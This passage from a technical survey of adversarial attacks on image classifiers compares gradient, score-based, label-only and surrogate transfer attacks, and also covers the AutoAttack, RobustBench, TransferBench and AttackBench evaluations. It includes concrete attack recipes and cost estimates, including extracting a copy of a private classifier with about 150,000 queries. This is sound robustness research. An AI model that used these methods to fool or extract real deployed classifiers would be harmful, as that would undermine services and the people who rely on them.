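Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already concluded that the network was as easy to fool in $L_2$ and $L_0$ as an undefended one. They combined many kinds of attack, including label-only ones, which gradient masking can't affect. They also found that rounding each pixel to black or white protects an ordinary network almost as well in $L_\infty$. This may explain why PGD performs poorly. Rounding at 0.5 cancels any change of 0.3 to a black or white pixel, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. But an attacker with an $L_2$ limit of just over 2 can push 16 pixels past the threshold. A network that had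 learned something like rounding would therefore look strong in $L_\infty$, and against PGD in $L_2$, but be weak against an attack that tries large changes directly.

The black-box attacks ZOO and NES estimate the gradients that PGD computes, so a flat loss stops them too. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two MNIST defences that penalise large or dissimilar logits during training. A single run of PGD left robust accuracies of 62% and 71%, and Bandits, which also estimates gradients, left 33% and 37%. Square Attack left 6% and 3%. PGD matched Square Attack only with 10,000 restarts. Even with one step per restart, that would take 20,000 passes, which is Square Attack's whole query limit.

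### CIFAR-10: usually the wrong loss

Gradient attacks usually beat black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, Square Attack beat every cross-entropy version of PGD on only four of the 28 defended models. The table shows those four and, for contrast, an adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 8/255, or 0.031.

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, best of three losses | Square Attack |
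|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 85.7% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 56.0% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| Level-set training | 78.9% | 40.2% | 48.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 34.2% | 33.5% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 44.8% | 44.8% | 53.1% |

In the first three rows, PGD only needed a better loss. With a loss based on logits, it beat Square Attack again.

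The exception is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The network's output therefore jumps as the image changes, and no choice of loss gives a reliable gradient. Square Attack, with 10 runs of 10,000 queries each, lowered the defence's robust accuracy to 8% on 500 images. Pintor and colleagues lowered it to 9% on 100 images with PGD by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points around the image. These results are too close to rank, so here too the black-box attack has no clear advantage over a white-box attack adapted to the defence. If the PGD attack draws new points at every step, 25 steps take 100,000 passes through the network, as many as the ten Square Attack runs combined.

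Label-only attacks can expose the same weaknesses. RayS flips the direction of change in one block of pixels, then uses a single query to check whether the new pattern still fools the model at the shortest distance found so far. It searches for a shorter distance along the new direction only if the pattern passes this check. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) reports that the attack reduced robust accuracy on several recent defences by up to 28 percentage points more than PGD did. The survey *Back in Black* (2021) states more generally that RayS has a higher success rate than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That can hardly apply to undefended networks, where PGD already succeeds on nearly every image.

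### Signs that an attack has failed

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among five warning signs of masked gradients listed by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The others are:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack with no distortion limit doesn't reach 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.

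The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators run at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the model's predicted labels. If either succeeds where the gradient attack fails, evaluators should suspect gradient masking.

The rule catches only some failures. On five of the CIFAR-10 models, the best cross-entropy PGD left a lower robust accuracy than Square Attack did, so the rule would not have flagged them. Stronger attacks showed that PGD had overestimated these models' robust accuracy by 17 to 34 percentage points. On one model, robust accuracy was 61% under PGD, 67% under Square Attack, and 27% under all of Croce and Hein's attacks combined.

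A black-box attack beating a gradient attack is also better evidence that the gradient attack was weak than that the defence is flawed. One of the nine MNIST models is mathematically proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy against any attack within the 0.3 limit. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack in the same test reduced it only to 94.88%, so the gradient attack was too weak even though the defence was sound.

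Pintor and colleagues look for failure inside the gradient attack itself, which avoids the expense of running a black-box attack. They define six failures, each with a test and a remedy:

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random draws |
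| Implementation errors | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another image | Keep the best image |
| Non-converging attack | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the loss's range | Change the step size or add steps |
| Non-adaptive attack | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even with no distortion limit | Change the loss |

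The third failure was a bug in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. Pintor and colleagues found that the code returned the final image even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

They applied the remedies to seven defences, and robust accuracy fell from 32–95% in the original tests to 0–9%. Each defence was tested on only 100 images, but the drops are far too large to be chance. They point out that passing all six tests doesn't prove a model robust, because a better attack may still exist.

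The query and time figures in these comparisons exclude the work of adapting an attack to a defence. On four of the seven defences, the better of two automatic versions of PGD did about as well as the hand-adapted attack. On the other three, it left the models with 28%, 12% and 51% accuracy, compared with 9%, 0% and about 1% under the hand-adapted attack. Pintor and colleagues say the last two remedies in the table are hard to automate. They also cite 13 defences with overestimated robustness that appeared after the 2019 guidelines, so written advice alone evidently doesn't replace adapting attacks by hand.

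### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to get a reliable result without any tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the distortion limit, and halves them and returns to the best image so far whenever progress stalls.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
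- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that steps towards a linear approximation of the class boundary, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** is the only black-box part. It is there for models whose gradients mislead the other three.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". If $y$ is the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the basic version is

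$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For logits of 4.4, 4.0 and 2.4, with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.4/2.0, or −0.2. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 still gives −0.2, so the scaling that made cross-entropy fail doesn't change the DLR. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by scaling.

The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. For an image that survives everything, the costs are as follows:

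| Part | Runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | at least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 |

The total is at least 8,800 passes per image, or 88 million for 10,000 such images. Square Attack accounts for more than half of the passes but a smaller share of the time, because it needs no backward passes. An evaluator can also drop each image after the first successful attack, so weak models take much less work to evaluate.

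Which part matters most depends on the dataset and the defence. The table gives robust accuracies from the 2020 tests.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level-set training | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
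| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On each of the nine MNIST models, adding the three gradient attacks to Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by at most 0.16 points. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the combination beats the best single attack, usually APGD with DLR, by a median of only 0.03 points. The other attacks mainly guard against models on which that attack does poorly. The largest gaps behind the best attack on the same model were 12 points for APGD with DLR, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

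AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By late 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its lowest accuracy under any known attack, so if a stronger attack adapted to the model lowers its accuracy further, the ranking shows how much AutoAttack overestimated its robustness.

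The ranking also flags a model if Square Attack beats all the gradient attacks. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, this rule would have flagged only k-winners-take-all among the CIFAR-10 models, but eight of the nine MNIST models, including the one with a proven guarantee. A flagged model therefore needs testing with a better attack, but its defence may still be sound.

Pintor and colleagues tested six published robust models, most of them from RobustBench, with the two APGD attacks. On each model, at least one attack failed on some of the ten images tested, even with no distortion limit, and they call these evaluations unreliable. However, the test used very few images and doesn't show how much lower the true accuracies are.

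### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks against models from RobustBench. All their experiments used ImageNet, so the results don't apply directly to MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked 5,000 images with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

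| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| Square Attack | Scores | over 40% | 16.1% |
| SignFlip | Labels | under 40% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | – | 43.8% |

The three attacks that use surrogates lost about 96% of their success. Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA four times the budget, but both still did far worse on the defended network than on the ordinary one. In a separate test, apparently at a looser distortion limit, doubling the queries raised the success rate of BASES from 13.8% to 14.1% and that of TREMBA from 32.7% to 37.8%.

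Part of the problem was that all of these surrogates had ordinary training. With adversarially trained surrogates, BASES improved from 1.3% to 12.6% against a defended model near the top of the ranking. The same change made surrogate attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 worse by an average of 35 points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence therefore risks choosing the wrong surrogate.

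Models that do well against AutoAttack mostly do well against black-box attacks too. One notable exception is the study's second-ranked model, which blends a robust network with an ordinary one. Seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training, probably because the ordinary network resembles the attackers' surrogates.

Square Attack falls further behind white-box attacks as images get larger. It achieved 99% of AutoAttack's reduction in accuracy on Mądry's MNIST network and 79% on the same group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On the defended ImageNet ResNet-50, its success rate was 37% of AutoAttack's. The distortion limits differ between these tests, and the query limits may too, but an ImageNet result probably understates how well score-based attacks work on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

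### Which results from undefended models carry over

The ranking of attacks by level of access carries over to defended models better than other results from undefended ones. On defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, a gradient attack with a suitable loss nearly always beats the score-based Square Attack, and in the ImageNet study Square Attack beats the label-only SignFlip. MNIST is an exception, since Square Attack tests defended models there better than standard PGD does. ZOO's near tie with the Carlini-Wagner attack is a weaker guide to results on defended models, because both attacks rely on gradients that a defence can shrink towards zero.

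High transfer rates don't carry over to defended models unless the surrogate has also been trained to be robust. A surrogate attack that succeeds efficiently on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore may not do so on a defended one.

Query counts change just as much. On Mądry's defended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Square Attack fooled 39% of the correctly classified images and used all 5,000 queries on each of the rest. Dividing the queries used on those failures by the number of successes gives about 7,800 queries per success, more than 50 times the mean of 147 on an undefended network with the same limit.

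## Attacks that combine surrogates with queries, 2019–2026

Since 2019, researchers have combined transfer attacks, which need only one query but leave the attacker no next step if they fail, with query attacks, which can continue until they succeed but don't use information from similar models. Some of the combined attacks start a query attack from an image that already fools a surrogate, and others use the surrogate's gradients to decide which changes to try. They need far fewer queries than query attacks alone, but much of the reduction depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target, which query counts don't measure.

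### Starting from a transferred example

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, attack each image as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates at once, using the sum of their losses.
2. Send the resulting image to the target model. If it fools the target, stop.
3. Otherwise, run a score-based attack that starts from this image but still measures distortion from the original.

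A failed transfer is still useful if it ends up near the class boundary. In the four-pixel classifier, suppose the $L_\infty$ limit is 0.04 and the surrogate has one of the four gradient signs wrong. The transferred image reduces A's lead from 0.4 to 0.08. The label is still A, but the query attack only has to correct one pixel.

The team tested this on 1,000 images from each dataset. The MNIST target and its three surrogates were pretrained networks from Bhagoji and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 target was a DenseNet with 93.1% accuracy, and its surrogates were three small LeNet-style networks. Each attack aimed for the class the model usually considered least likely. The limits were 4,000 queries per image and an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. For step 3, the team used either NES or AutoZOOM adapted to $L_\infty$.

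They divided all queries, including those used on failures, by the number of successes, which avoids the bias of averaging over successes only. The table also has an estimate for a simpler attacker, who checks whether the adversarial image made on the surrogate fools the target and, if it doesn't, starts the query attack from the original image.

| Dataset and query attack | Success, plain | Success, hybrid | Queries per success, plain | Transfer check, then plain attack (estimate) | Queries per success, hybrid |
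|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 1,020 | 282 |
| MNIST, NES | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,570 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 680 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 580 | 340 |

The hybrid attack uses 69% to 82% fewer queries per success than the plain one. Part of the saving comes from the 63% of images that transfer directly. The rest comes from better starting points, which account for at least a quarter of the saving in every row and more than half for AutoZOOM on MNIST. These shares are minimums because the estimate assumes that the plain attack succeeds on every image that transfers. If it fails on some of them, better starting points account for more of the saving.

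The choice of target and settings can affect query counts more than the surrogates do. Plain NES took 1,091 queries per success on CIFAR-10 here, while Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 4,910 at the same distortion limit, even though their target classes should have been easier on average. These counts differ by a factor of 4.5, whereas the surrogates reduced NES's queries by a factor of 3.2.

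The surrogates barely helped against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, even though these attacks were untargeted. AutoZOOM's queries per success fell from 2,632 to 2,532 on CIFAR-10 and from 50,102 to 49,776 on MNIST, where its success rate was only 7.5%. Replacing the CIFAR-10 surrogates with two adversarially trained ones raised direct transfer to the defended network from 10.1% to 40.7%, and reduced queries per success by 20.5% for AutoZOOM and 32.1% for NES. But the new surrogates lowered direct transfer to the ordinary DenseNet from 63.6% to 18.4%.

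Using both ordinary and defended surrogates doesn't solve this problem for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence. Suya, Chi and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of their five CIFAR-10 surrogates, and none worked well against both targets. With all five, 63.5% of attacks transferred to the ordinary network but only 9.5% to the defended one. They suspect that PGD concentrates on the ordinary surrogates because their losses are easier to change. An attacker could instead try different combinations on the first few images and keep the one that transfers best.

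They also used the labels from the query attack to retrain the surrogates as the attack went on. On MNIST, this further reduced AutoZOOM's query count from 282 to 194 and NES's from 1,000 to 671. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's count rose from 276 to 459 and NES's from 340 to 427, because the retrained surrogates' examples transferred much less often. They have no clear explanation but suggest that the new training images were too similar to one another. The retraining set consisted of the 1,000 attacked images and altered copies of them, so the surrogates may also have lost some of what they had learned from the full training set.

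### Attacking the easiest images first

An attacker who needs a certain number of misclassified images, but can use any of them, can save more queries by choosing which images to attack first. Suya, Chi and colleagues start with the images that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest PGD steps, which the attacker can determine without queries. Against the defended CIFAR-10 network, with ordinary surrogates, this order produced ten successes out of 1,000 images in an average of 20 queries, compared with 101 for a random order.

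After one transfer attempt per image, the attacker also has the target's scores for all the failures. The team sorted the failures by how close those scores were to a misclassification and ran AutoZOOM on the closest first. Ten more successes took 1,248 queries in this order, 3,465 when the failures were sorted by PGD steps, and 26,336 in random order.

The same attack on the same model can thus average 125 or 2,634 queries per success, depending only on the order of the images. The order makes no difference if the attacker has to fool all of them.

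### Using the surrogate's gradient to choose directions

Suya, Chi and colleagues had also hoped to guide the query attack with the surrogates' gradients. They dropped the idea after finding that the gradients of surrogate and target were almost perpendicular on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, found a way to use even weak agreement. Their method, P-RGF ("prior-guided random gradient-free"), estimates the target's gradient from random directions, as NES does, but tilts each one towards the surrogate's gradient:

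$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, r_i.$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to unit length, and $r_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. With $\lambda = 1$, every direction is $v$, and with $\lambda = 1/d$ in $d$ dimensions, the surrogate has no influence.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the number of directions, $q$, and on how well the two gradients agree. Cheng and colleagues measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between them, $\alpha$, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They derive

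$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 dq - \alpha^4 d(d+2q-2) - 1}$$

for intermediate values of $\alpha$. If $\alpha^2$ is at most $1/(d+2q-2)$, the best $\lambda$ is 0. If $\alpha^2$ is at least $(2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$, the best $\lambda$ is 1, and the attacker should simply use the surrogate's gradient and save the queries.

With 50 directions, that upper threshold is a cosine of only 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on MNIST. If all entries of both gradients had the same size, the surrogate would need to get only 59% of the signs right on CIFAR-10 and 67% on MNIST. The threshold is low because random directions provide so little information about the gradient. On CIFAR-10, 50 random directions leave a squared error of 98.4%, by the error formula for random-direction estimates, while a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.18 leaves about 97%.

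Gradients that are "almost perpendicular" can therefore still be useful. A gradient with a cosine of 0.1 gives as good an estimate as 31 random directions on CIFAR-10, though only about 8 on MNIST. Combining such a gradient with 50 random directions at the best $\lambda$ lowers the CIFAR-10 error from 98.4% to 98.1%. The gain is small for one step, but PGD adds up many such steps.

The attacker has to use queries to estimate $\alpha$. One query gives the slope of the target's loss along $v$, and several more along random directions give an estimate of the gradient's total length. P-RGF repeats the length estimate only occasionally because the length usually changes slowly. According to *Back in Black*, P-RGF had higher success rates and used fewer queries than its competitors on most of the ImageNet networks in its tests.

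Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, use the surrogate to make the search more varied. They give each class a random weight and compute which change to the image would most increase the weighted sum of the surrogate's logits. Each new set of weights gives another direction that should noticeably change the target's output, whereas random noise mostly doesn't. In SimBA, these directions reduced queries on ImageNet by a factor of two to three. In the label-only Boundary Attack, they gave a median distortion about a third of HopSkipJump's. An untrained surrogate didn't produce the same variety, so the benefit depends on what the surrogate has learned.

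### Comparing attackers with the same resources

Tashiro and colleagues also used these directions for gradient estimation, in an attack called ODS-RGF, and reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack. But ODS-RGF had four pretrained surrogates and Square Attack had none. Suya, Suri and colleagues built their taxonomy of black-box attacks to expose this kind of mismatch. Its four axes describe what the attacker has:

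| Axis | Possible values, from least to most helpful |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final image | None, or interactive access |
| Feedback from each query | Label, top-k scores, or all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No, partial or complete overlap with the distribution of the target's training data |
| Quantity of that data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

They treat pretrained models as an addition to these axes and rate the quality of the data by what those models learned from.

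The axes give 24 combinations, and the team found no published attacks for half of them. These include the case they consider perhaps the most relevant in practice, in which the attacker has plenty of images but only partial or no overlap with the target's data. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker's data usually overlaps completely with the target's.

For a fairer comparison with ODS-RGF, Square Attack was also tested in a version that uses the same four surrogates. This version first tries to transfer an adversarial example from the surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the images where the transfer fails. ODS-RGF and both versions of Square Attack were tested in the set-up of Tashiro and colleagues, with 300 correctly classified ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 target.

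| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as plain Square Attack but more than ten times as many as Square Attack with surrogates. If the images that failed to transfer took Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% must have transferred on the first attempt.

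The effect could be even larger on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Bhagoji and colleagues' iterated FGSM transferred on about 99% of images at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and Square Attack took a mean of 147 queries on another network at the same limit. If both figures held for a single target, trying transfer first would take fewer than 3 queries per image on average. Even if each remaining image took 2,000 queries, the mean would be only about 23, so the query count would mainly reflect how good the surrogates are.

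### Downloading, training or extracting a surrogate

A low query count doesn't include the work of getting the surrogates. Suya, Chi and colleagues explicitly make the usual assumption that the attacker already has local models for the same task, or has similar training data and knows the target's architecture. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) likewise assumes that many pretrained models are easily accessible online. That is true for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but much less so for a company's private classifier.

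Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that transfer attacks often rely on knowing the target's training dataset and number of classes. They conclude that published transfer rates therefore overestimate success in a true black-box setting.

An attacker without suitable data or models can try to extract a surrogate from the target itself. In data-free extraction, the attacker generates artificial images, asks the target to label them and trains a copy on the answers. Many methods train the image generator at the same time, which takes a very large number of queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues cite DisGuide, which needs at least 4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 model.

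Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use an existing text-to-image model instead of training a generator. They prompt it with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and pretrain the copy on the resulting images. Pretraining takes no queries because the class name serves as the label. They then query the target once for each image in a selected subset and train the copy further on the labels the target returns.

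On CIFAR-10, the copy was 80.6% accurate before the first query. Its accuracy rose to about 81.5% with 5,000 queries and 87.9% with 200,000, compared with about 93% for the target. One passage in the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but the results table doesn't support this. DisGuide reached 12.6% with 5,000 queries, barely better than guessing. However, it is designed to use millions of queries, so this result is weak evidence of how good its final copy would be.

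With 150,000 queries, untargeted adversarial examples from the copy fooled the target on 64% to 71% of images, depending on the gradient method. The best of five earlier methods achieved 33% to 55% with the same number of queries. For both iterated methods, the targeted success rates, 70.7% and 66.9%, were almost identical to the untargeted ones. Causing a chosen misclassification is normally harder than causing any misclassification, so the untargeted attacks were probably weaker than they could have been.

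The attacker pays for different things depending on where the surrogate comes from. The table uses the same rates as before, 0.1 seconds and 0.24 cents per query.

| Source of the surrogate | What the attacker needs | Queries before the first attack | Query time | Query price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | A published model for the same task | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Training on public data | Labelled images and computation | 0 | 0 | $0 |
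| Extraction with a ready-made image generator | The generator, class names and computation | 150,000 | 4.2 hours | $360 |
| Extraction with DisGuide | Computation | at least 4 million | at least 4.6 days | at least $9,600 |

The three LeNet-style surrogates in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* needed no queries to train, and 63.6% of their targeted CIFAR-10 examples transferred directly. Shi and colleagues used 150,000 queries to reach a similar targeted rate. The target networks and test settings differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many queries access to the right data can save.

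Shi and colleagues describe their method as using no real data. The attacker supplies none, but the image generator was trained on a huge collection of real pictures and can easily produce everyday classes such as cats and ships. By the reasoning that Suya, Suri and colleagues apply to pretrained classifiers, the attacker benefits from that data through the generator. A target with unusual classes, such as defects in a particular machine part, would be a much harder test.

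Four fifths of the test images were already within the copy's reach before any queries, so the contribution of the 150,000 labels to the attack is also unclear. Measuring the zero-query copy's transfer rate at the same distortion limit would show how much they added.

### When many images can share the set-up

An extraction that takes 150,000 queries averages 1,500 queries per image over 100 images and 15 per image over 10,000. Whether extraction is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of images as well as the alternative.

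Suppose adversarial images made on a copy fool the target 71% of the time, and the attacker uses Square Attack on the rest, at 147 queries per image. By the same calculation as for ZOO and the 2017 surrogate, extraction starts to save queries at about 1,460 images. If extraction takes 4 million queries, as with DisGuide, and the transfer rate is the same, it starts to save queries at about 39,000 images, almost four times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

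But Square Attack needs confidence scores, while both extraction methods can work with labels alone. HopSkipJump is a closer alternative against a service that returns only labels. It found adversarial examples within 8/255 for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries per image. If attacks using the copy succeed equally often at that limit, an extraction that takes 150,000 queries matches HopSkipJump's total after about 150 images, and one that takes 4 million matches it after about 4,000.

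Dividing the set-up over many images is fair only if the attacker has that many to attack and the target stays the same long enough. If the owner retrains the classifier every week, the attacker can divide the set-up only over that week's images.

Leaving out the work of training a downloaded model is reasonable when estimating what a particular attacker would have to do, but not when showing that one algorithm is better than another, unless both get the same model. The attack also requires local computation for each image. With three surrogates and 100 PGD steps, the hybrid attack makes 600 local passes per image before its first query, more than twice the 282 queries it takes per success with AutoZOOM on MNIST.

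### TransferBench

Some newer attacks aim to succeed with only a few queries by adjusting the weight given to each surrogate. They alternate between computing an adversarial example on the weighted surrogates and sending it to the target, whose output they use to update the weights. Cai, Song and colleagues developed one such attack, BASES (*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*), because earlier combined attacks still needed hundreds of queries for a high success rate, especially in targeted attacks.

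Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, tested whether these adjustments help. Their benchmark measures success rates and mean queries per success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It covers eight published attacks, including hybrid batch attacks and BASES, along with simpler baselines. In the original papers, the number of surrogates ranged from 3 to 20, so an attack could look better merely because it had more models to draw on. Brau and colleagues vary the relationship between surrogates and target in three ways:

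- **Homogeneous:** the surrogates belong to the same family of architectures as the target.
- **Heterogeneous:** they belong to different families.
- **Robust:** the target has been trained to resist attacks.

The choice of surrogates mattered most. Attacks transferred well between models of the same family, but success rates fell sharply across families, and robust targets remained difficult for every method. Brau and colleagues attribute most of the reported gains to the surrogates' similarity to the target rather than to the design of the attacks. This agrees with Djilani and colleagues, who found that BASES lost nearly all its success against an adversarially trained network.

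Brau and colleagues found that adjusting the surrogates' weights gave "little to no benefit" and never improved on weighting them equally. The published attacks did worse than the baselines in all scenarios. Using queries only to check whether an image already fooled the target, without changing the weights, worked better.

That last result shows how evaluators can credit the wrong part of an attack. An attack that sends ten different images has ten chances to succeed, even if it makes no use of the first nine answers. Comparing it with a transfer attack that gets a single attempt makes the adjustments look useful, but the extra attempts may account for the whole improvement, so a fair baseline needs the same number of attempts.

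Queries can still help after a transfer fails. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, they raised the success rate on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from about 63% to between 89% and nearly 100%. But the images that didn't transfer took 770 to 3,376 queries per success. That is enough for AutoZOOM or NES to search around the failed image, while a handful of queries may not be enough to show which surrogates resemble the target.

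Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, note that there is still no standard framework for testing transferability and warn that existing evaluations may be biased. Brau and colleagues regard developing a transfer attack that is reliable and uses few queries as an open problem.

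## Benchmarks with a common budget, 2023–2026

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks they tested, and each paper chose its own limits. Since 2023, three studies have compared many attacks under a common budget, but each study limits a different resource. AttackBench allows each gradient attack the same number of passes through the target model. BlackboxBench gives each query attack the same query limit. The *SoK* review by Suya and colleagues gives each transfer attack the same running time. None of the three covers white-box, query and transfer attacks together. AttackBench's CIFAR-10 results also show that the choice of implementation can affect an attack's measured performance more than the choice of attack does.

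### A limit of 2,000 passes

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran the attacks untargeted, with default settings, against five networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each attack could use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

Rewriting 102 programs to respect this limit would have risked new bugs. Instead, the team put a wrapper around the target model, which does three things:

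- It counts the forward and backward passes for each image.
- It keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, even if the attack's own code would return a later and worse one.
- After 2,000 passes it returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress.

Minimum-norm attacks fit this scheme directly. For a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, AttackBench searches for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image. In $L_2$ the search starts at 1. It halves the limit after a success or doubles it after a failure until it has one of each, then bisects the gap between them. The search runs the attack ten times, with about 200 passes per run. If the smallest adversarial change has size 0.3 and the attack always succeeds when the limit allows it, the runs at 1 and 0.5 succeed and the run at 0.25 fails. The remaining seven runs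 narrow the answer to within 0.002.

Cinà and colleagues cut the number of passes most for the Carlini-Wagner attack, from 400,000 at full strength to 2,000. Those 2,000 passes covered both the search for the constant $c$ and all the optimisation steps.

### The robustness curve and the optimality score

For every attack $a$ and network, AttackBench draws the robustness curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, the network's accuracy at each distortion limit $\varepsilon$. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, $\rho$, and the benchmark measures the area underneath:

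$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

Areas from different networks aren't comparable, because some networks are more accurate or more robust than others. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with an imaginary best attack, $a^\star$, which takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. They set $\varepsilon_0$ to the distortion at which the curve of $a^\star$ reaches zero, and define the attack's optimality on that network as

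$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^\star}}.$$

An attack scores from 0, if it fools no additional image, to 1 (100%), if it matches the best distance on every image. The ranking uses each attack's average score over all networks.

Suppose two attacks run on five images, the first of which the network already misclassifies:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
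|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | fails |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best of both | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is 0.8 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.5, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 0.40. The area under a curve equals the mean distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ and any failure counted as $\varepsilon_0$. This area is 0.20 for the best attack and 0.22 for both A and B. Subtracting each area from 0.40 gives 0.20 for the best attack and 0.18 for A and B, so A and B each score $0.18/0.20 = 90\%$.

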